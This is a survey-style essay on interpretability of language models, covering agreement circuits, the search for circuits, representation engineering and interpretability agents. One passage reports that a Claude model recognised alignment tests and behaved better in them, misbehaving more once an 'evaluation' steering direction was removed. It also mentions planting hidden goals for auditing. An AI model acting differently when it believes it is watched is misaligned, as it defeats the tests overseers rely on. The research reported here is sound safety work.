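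Boleda calls processing near-discrete when a small part of a network plays an interpretable causal role in handling a single piece of linguistic information. In a pre-transformer translation system, researchers changed one neuron at the English word "supported", which switched the French verb from the past ("a appuyé") to the present ("appuie"). Changing another neuron turned the Spanish for "the interested parties" from the feminine "las partes interesadas" into the masculine "los partidos interesados". The noun changed along with the endings, and the new phrase was grammatical but can refer only to political parties.

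Other findings show less discrete structure. In the same system, gender and number were spread over more neurons than tense. About 90% of the attention heads in GPT-2 small respond to several unrelated properties. Boleda argues that the remaining 10% still need explaining, because networks could spread everything out but evidently don't.

Boleda's definition concerns the size and role of a part more than the values it takes. A single neuron that tracked how formal a text is would satisfy it, even if the neuron's value varied smoothly. To show that a model treats grammatical number as discrete, researchers would also need to find that the values for singular and plural form two groups with few in between. Boleda acknowledges that her definition is still fuzzy.

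### When does a state represent number?

Geiger, Harding and Icard give three conditions for saying that an internal state represents a property:

- Information: the state carries information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: the state can be wrong about the property.

The agreement circuit in Pythia-1b shows how these apply to grammatical number. Swapping one attention head's output between a sentence with a singular subject and its plural counterpart made the model prefer the other verb form. The sentences differ only in the subject's number, so the head's output must have carried that information, and later parts of the model must have used it. The swap also created a mismatch. The sentence had a singular subject, but the head's output was the one for a plural subject, and the model preferred the wrong verb form.

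That mismatch was artificial. To find a natural one, researchers could look at the state before the verb in "the key to the cabinets", where the correct verb is "is":

| State before the verb | Model's verb | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| singular | is | no error |
| plural | are | the state misrepresents the subject |
| singular | are | the state is right, but something later outweighs it |
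| plural | is | the state is wrong, but something else determines the verb |

GPT-2's results show why behaviour alone can't distinguish the two rows with "are". Futrell and Mahowald also compared the probability of the same verb after different subjects. "Is" was always more probable after a singular subject than after a plural one, even in sentences where GPT-2 wrongly preferred "are". In those sentences, GPT-2 may have represented the subject's number correctly but had a general preference for "are" that outweighed it, or it may have represented the number only weakly.

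### Error or a different rule?

The table assumes that the state is supposed to represent the number of the subject. A "plural" state in "the key to the cabinets" would then be wrong. But if the state represents the number of the nearest noun, the network is correctly following a different rule. We have to decide which rule the network is following before we can call the wrong verb an error.

We could write every exception into the rule, as we could for the imagined network that gets one pair of objects wrong in the equality task, but then no state would misrepresent anything. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that we can speak of misrepresentation only if we sometimes prefer a simpler description to a more accurate one. On many accounts, a state that can't be wrong doesn't represent anything, so the claim that a network represents number depends on the same preference.

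Description length gives one way to justify the preference. In the example with 1,000 sentences, it took 286 bits to identify the 50 exceptions. Suppose that 40 of them have subjects like "a group of students", and that the network always treats such subjects as plural. If adding this to the rule takes 20 bits, and identifying the 10 remaining exceptions takes about 81, the total is 101. The longer rule is the better description, and the 40 sentences are not errors. Many English speakers also accept "a group of students are", as Boleda points out. If the 50 exceptions had nothing in common, a separate clause for each would probably take more bits than it saved, and it would be reasonable to call them errors.

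Geiger, Harding and Icard mention another possible justification. If a larger system treats certain answers as errors and corrects them, the simpler rule is an ideal towards which the network moves. Training does not reliably play this role for agreement in language models. It penalises poor predictions of text, and the subject rule is only part of what makes a prediction good. Pythia-1b was slightly worse at agreement at the end of its training than early on.

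Linguists face the same choice with people, who get about 15% of these verbs wrong. They usually distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. Millière thinks knowing the algorithms inside language models would let us draw this distinction for the models too. For example, if GPT-2's internal state were correct but it still produced the wrong verb, that would be a failure of performance.

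### What findings would favour each view?

The positions are partly compatible, because they concern different levels and each may be right about different properties. But they lead researchers to expect different findings.

| Position | Finding that would support it |
|---|---|
| Rules are real patterns (Futrell and Mahowald) | The subject rule keeps predicting new sentences, while different models produce agreement through different, untidy mechanisms |
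| Models implement specific algorithms (Millière) | A simple mapping locates the subject's number, and exchanging it has the predicted effect with new words and new kinds of sentence |
| Models may contain formal structures (McCoy) | Interventions reveal operations that one formal theory proposes and its rivals don't |
| Symbols describe the problem (Griffiths and colleagues) | Models come close to the rule without any internal variables that match it, and depart from it in ways that follow the statistics of their training data |
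| Models combine discrete and continuous processing (Boleda) | The same search finds small, switch-like parts for grammar but only widely spread, graded ones for word meaning |
| Behaviour doesn't reveal the algorithm (Resnik; Nair and Phillips) | Models and people choose the same verbs, but interventions and reading times point to different steps |

Finding a linguistic rule in a network would usually be easier to interpret than failing to find one. Futrell and Mahowald illustrate this with c-command, a relation between positions in a syntactic tree that helps determine what a pronoun can refer to. In "Mark's brother combs himself", "himself" must refer to the brother because "Mark's brother" c-commands it and "Mark" alone does not. They imagine a neuron that is positive for a pair of words exactly when the first c-commands the second. Such a neuron would show that c-command is useful for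 predicting English and that a network can learn it with little built-in knowledge of language, though they don't expect any real result to be so clean. Failing to find c-command in a model could mean that the method missed it, that people need it but models don't, or that neither needs it.

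## Is it better to start from a symbolic hypothesis or from the components?

A failed search for c-command would be hard to interpret because the researchers would have chosen in advance what to look for. Starting from the components avoids that choice, but researchers may then find a circuit and be unable to say what it does. The table compares the two approaches. A false positive is a wrong explanation that passes the test, and a miss is a correct explanation that the search doesn't find.

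| | From an algorithm (top-down) | From the components (bottom-up) |
|---|---|---|
| Needed beforehand | an algorithm with named variables | a behaviour, a set of prompts, and a choice of unit, such as heads or features |
| What the researcher searches | places or directions in the activations that could hold each variable | subsets of components and connections |
| Success | swaps change the output as the algorithm predicts | the circuit reproduces the behaviour, and people can say what its parts do |
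| Typical false positive | a flexible map that computes the algorithm itself | a circuit that works only on the prompts used to find it |
| Typical miss | an algorithm that nobody proposed | a backup part that matters only when others fail |
| Main cost | thinking of candidates, then fitting a map at each layer | working out by hand what the parts do |
| Size of model reached | billions of weights, for simple tasks | 70 billion weights, for one task and after months of work |

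Neither approach clearly scales better, since both have been applied to large models only on a narrow task or on single prompts. Bottom-up results can also depend heavily on how the prompts are worded. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that circuits from one widely used search method change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts for the same behaviour.

### Who supplies the hypothesis?

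Top-down work can only support or reject algorithms that someone has thought of. A list of the obvious ways to add modulo 113 would not have included rotations, which researchers found by examining a trained network. For ordinary text, Sun and Toneva point out that it is difficult to write even one complete algorithm for predicting the next word. Bottom-up work on ordinary text is also difficult, because a search for the important components may return the entire model.

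Bottom-up researchers also make assumptions, as Vilas and colleagues emphasise. Researchers using this approach decide which components to examine, which inputs to vary and which changes in behaviour to count. Neuroscientists once hoped that detailed maps of the brain's connections would lead to explanations of cognition, but a later critic wrote that such projects had "overpromised and underdelivered". He and colleagues mention the worm *C. elegans*. Researchers have mapped all its neurons and connections, but the map alone doesn't explain how the worm behaves.

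*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues that circuit discovery in large models is mostly top-down in practice, because it usually can't find a circuit for an algorithm nobody specified beforehand. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, likewise complain that interpretability has largely confirmed existing hypotheses, whereas prompting experiments revealed abilities nobody had thought to look for. The indirect object circuit partly fits this description, since Wang and colleagues chose the task for its simple algorithm. But there are exceptions besides modular addition. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists several unexpected discoveries inside language models, including signs that they plan ahead and represent whether they know facts about a person or thing.

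The better starting point therefore depends on what people already know. If they have a few specific competing hypotheses, such as the subject rule and the nearest-noun rule, a top-down test can compare them directly. If they have no plausible hypothesis, examining the components is a better way to find one.

### How hard is the search?

A network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ subsets of neurons, so nobody can try them all. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether a cleverer method could always avoid this explosion. They studied MLPs and treated each neuron as a separate component. Some of their results concern circuits that only have to work on known inputs:

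| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the network's answer | NP-complete |
| Find at most u neurons whose removal changes the answer | NP-complete |
| Find at most k neurons that carry over another input's answer when their values are swapped in | NP-complete |
| Find neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | efficient |
| Find a working circuit and one neuron that it can't do without | efficient |

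Proposed solutions to an NP-complete problem are quick to check, but no known method finds one efficiently in every case. Finding a circuit remains hard even when the network is shallow or the circuit must be small. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can even guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size.

The first task is even harder if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, because just checking a candidate may require trying them all. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference in difficulty partly explains why some circuits look faithful on a test set but fail on other inputs.

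A researcher who starts with an algorithm in mind still faces the problem, because finding which neurons hold a variable is very similar to the swapping task in the third row. Distributed alignment search gradually adjusts a rotation instead of searching over neurons, which is practical but may miss the best alignment.

The last task in the table is easy because it only requires a quasi-minimal circuit, which contains at least one essential neuron but may contain many superfluous ones. The full network gives the right answer and the empty one usually doesn't, so if neurons are removed one at a time, in any order, at some step removing a single neuron must break the circuit. Testing the halfway point, and then repeatedly halving the range that remains, finds such a step among 1,000 neurons in about ten tests. The neurons left just before that step form a quasi-minimal circuit. Adolfi and colleagues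 suggest that automated methods such as ACDC produce interesting results in some cases partly because they are well suited to finding circuits of this kind. The superfluous neurons would also help explain why the results of such methods vary so much between tasks.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) distinguish four grades of minimality in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their toy network has two inputs, A and B, and six parts. Part 1 computes B, parts 2 and 3 each compute A, parts 4 and 5 each compute "A xor B", and part 6 is always 0. The network combines all six with exclusive or (xor). Parts 2 and 3 cancel, as do parts 4 and 5, so the output is B.

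| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing some single part breaks the circuit | all six parts |
| Locally minimal | removing any single part breaks it | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | removing any combination of parts breaks it | 2 and 4 |
| Smallest | no working circuit has fewer parts | 1 |

The circuit with parts 1, 2 and 3 passes every test that removes one part at a time, even though parts 2 and 3 cancel each other and could both be removed. The circuit with parts 2 and 4 has no unnecessary parts, but it suggests that the network calculates B from A, while the smallest circuit suggests that the network copies B. Even a strict standard of minimality can therefore leave a choice between different explanations.

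For the vision models in their experiments, Hadad and colleagues could also prove that a circuit's output stays close to the network's over a continuous range of inputs, not just on the inputs tested. Such a proof makes the circuit more trustworthy but doesn't show what its parts do.

The hardness results describe the worst case, and trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far is against this. They also note that good software exists for some other NP-complete problems, and that researchers might adapt it to find circuits for known inputs.

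### Directions without an algorithm

Researchers also use "top-down" for representation engineering, an approach that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. It looks for directions in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and changes the model's behaviour by moving the activations along them. In a simple version,

direction = activations on a prompt with the concept − activations on a similar prompt without it

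new h = h + strength × direction

A negative strength suppresses the concept. Unlike the top-down work compared above, this method proposes no algorithm. It doesn't specify what computes the concept or what later layers do with it.

The method has been useful in practice. Google DeepMind describes how Anthropic used it on its 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's usual alignment tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become good at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When researchers subtracted a direction for "this is an evaluation", the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of prompts, and directions from sparse autoencoders did no better. But steering can have side effects, and Google DeepMind considers it a core difficulty to confirm that a change in behaviour comes from the model's beliefs about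 being tested.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott report further successes in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), including models that are more honest, resist attacks better or have unlearned dangerous knowledge. Hendrycks helped develop the method, so this is not an independent assessment.

A direction can also become part of a mechanistic explanation. For example, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply. This is a testable claim about one variable, but a description of the full algorithm would also have to explain how the model recognises that a request is harmful.

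### Does a short explanation of a large model exist?

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering because they doubt that mechanistic explanation can succeed. Their article is partly a response to an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who gives overriding importance to understanding what models think.

Their main argument is about compression. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte, a billion times less. They argue that if such a short explanation captured what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. A summary could describe the general pattern but would leave out rare cases, where safety problems often arise. They compare models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule.

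They also point to earlier studies. In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, researchers spent months finding the components involved in one task, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In an earlier study, a neuron in BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers used a different set of sentences.

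The compression argument gives good reason to doubt that everything a model does has a short description, and Huang and colleagues, who decompiled small transformers, don't expect one either. The argument is weaker for a single behaviour. One of their exact translations shrank from 16 million lines to three because the network was far larger than its task required. This agrees with Hendrycks and Hiscott's reasoning, since a much smaller network could do the same job, but it also shows that a large network can have a short explanation. A language model may similarly use a simple procedure for agreement alongside much other computation. An explanation can also be useful without covering rare cases if researchers measure where it stops working, as Li and colleagues did when they separated the inputs that fitted an algorithm from those that didn't.

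In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue against the more general claim that networks are too complex for theory. They observe that researchers can record every weight and activation, which is rarely possible with other complex systems, and they list simple laws that already predict some properties of training. But they agree that a useful theory must leave out detail, and theirs mainly concerns averages and other coarse statistics. They compare their theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Their argument gives reason to expect some theory of networks, but it doesn't show that particular behaviours have short symbolic descriptions.

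Another reply is to change the networks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI reports that it can often make models easier to interpret by training them with most of their weights forced to zero, which leaves each neuron with few connections. OpenAI calls this a very ambitious bet, and Google DeepMind sees no sign that such methods will become efficient enough for the most advanced models.

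### Full explanations or useful interventions?

Barez and colleagues distinguish six orientations in interpretability research. The sharpest disagreement is between the ambitious orientation, which aims for complete mechanistic understanding, and the pragmatic one, which judges methods by how well they perform on safety tasks.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from the ambitious camp to the pragmatic one. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress mainly by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations. The team now thinks it would have learned more from practical tests. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built from a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The team still finds sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but recommends first trying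 simple methods such as prompting and probes.

Nanda (2025) presented the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead". This is a notable change of mind, because Nanda led the work that explained modular addition in such detail. In *Why I’m Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, another researcher says they looked for the circuits behind refusal in a small Gemma model and found almost nothing of interest. The essay argues that if the methods worked well, the field would already have mapped many interesting circuits in models with 7 billion weights.

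Supporters of the ambitious aim reply that it is too early to give up. According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, researchers keep finding simpler and more rigorously faithful circuits, and understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is happening in a model. A forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that practical tests favour whatever improves the score, whether or not it produces understanding.

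That objection matters for symbolic descriptions because a successful intervention is weak evidence for any particular algorithm. The direction that revealed Sonnet's misbehaviour worked even though nobody knew how the model recognised tests. But practical tests can also measure understanding. In one of Google DeepMind's examples, researchers train a hidden goal into a model, and a second team that doesn't know the goal has to find it. People could test a symbolic description in a similar way by using it to predict a model's answers on sentences they had not yet tried.

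### Moving between the levels

Vilas and colleagues recommend working on several levels at once, so that findings at each level limit what is plausible at the others. They illustrate this with factual recall, for which they had suggested a program that raises the scores of words associated with "France" and "capital". Their procedure has roughly these steps:

1. Define the ability precisely. A fact has a subject, a relation and an attribute, and the model has to supply the missing attribute.
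2. Propose an algorithm, such as the one that raises and combines scores.
3. Break the algorithm into operations that a transformer could perform. One candidate is a key-value memory, in which a "key" detects a pattern and the matching "value" supplies associated information.
4. Look for components that could carry out these operations, using interventions to narrow the search.
5. Derive a prediction that would probably fail if the proposal were wrong. Here, in an MLP in the middle layers, some vectors in the first weight matrix should respond to the subject, and the matching vectors in the second should promote its attributes.
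6. Revise the other levels whenever the results change one of them.

Researchers should make the same measurements in an untrained network and compare the proposal with at least one serious alternative. They should also check that the method would show when the mechanism is absent, ideally on a system whose design they already know.

Knowing where a component is isn't enough to understand what it does. Researchers found that MLPs in the middle layers of a GPT model carry factual information, but changing those layers did not reliably edit the facts. Vilas and colleagues suggest that a step-by-step account of recall might have led to a better understanding of what the layers do. Similarly, neuroscientists knew where the brain's speech circuits were long before theories of the steps involved in speech clarified what each part does.

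### Can AI agents propose and test the hypotheses?

This back-and-forth takes a lot of work, and researchers are beginning to give parts of it to AI agents. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built a system that observes a component, proposes what it does, and tests the proposal by intervening on the network. If the test fails, the system tries another hypothesis.

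They evaluated it on 84 small transformers trained to follow known RASP programs, so they knew the correct description of each component. The agent received the circuit and a few input-output examples, but no description of the task. After testing its hypotheses, it also assigned each component to one of five categories, such as "combiner".

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
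|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category correct | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Task identified | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

Always choosing the most common category would have scored 44%, so the first row overstates the agents' ability. Qwen chose the right category for two thirds of the components but identified only a quarter of the tasks. The stronger models usually based their first hypotheses on what they had observed, and their failures more often came later, from incomplete tests, faulty code or questions they left unresolved. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run.

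The team also tested the agents on a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Claude explained eight of the ten components correctly, and GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. Newer models may do better. But in both experiments people had already located the circuit, so the agents didn't have to solve the search problem that Adolfi and colleagues analysed.

Letting an agent design its own experiments doesn't always help. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* compared such an agent with a model that received a fixed set of results and answered once, and the two did about equally well across six published circuits. Some apparent mistakes were due to problems with the published descriptions. For instance, earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but on 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token only 42% of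 the time.

Other systems automate more of the process. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses agents to explain known features and find new ones. *Mechanist* (2026) starts from a topic that a person supplies, proposes hypotheses, chooses among 32 interpretability methods, and revises its hypotheses after checking the results. Such systems could ease the main bottleneck of each approach by suggesting algorithms that nobody had considered and describing components faster than people can. But an agent that tries thousands of hypotheses will also find more wrong ones that pass a weak test, so researchers will need to withhold some inputs and interventions until it has committed to an explanation.
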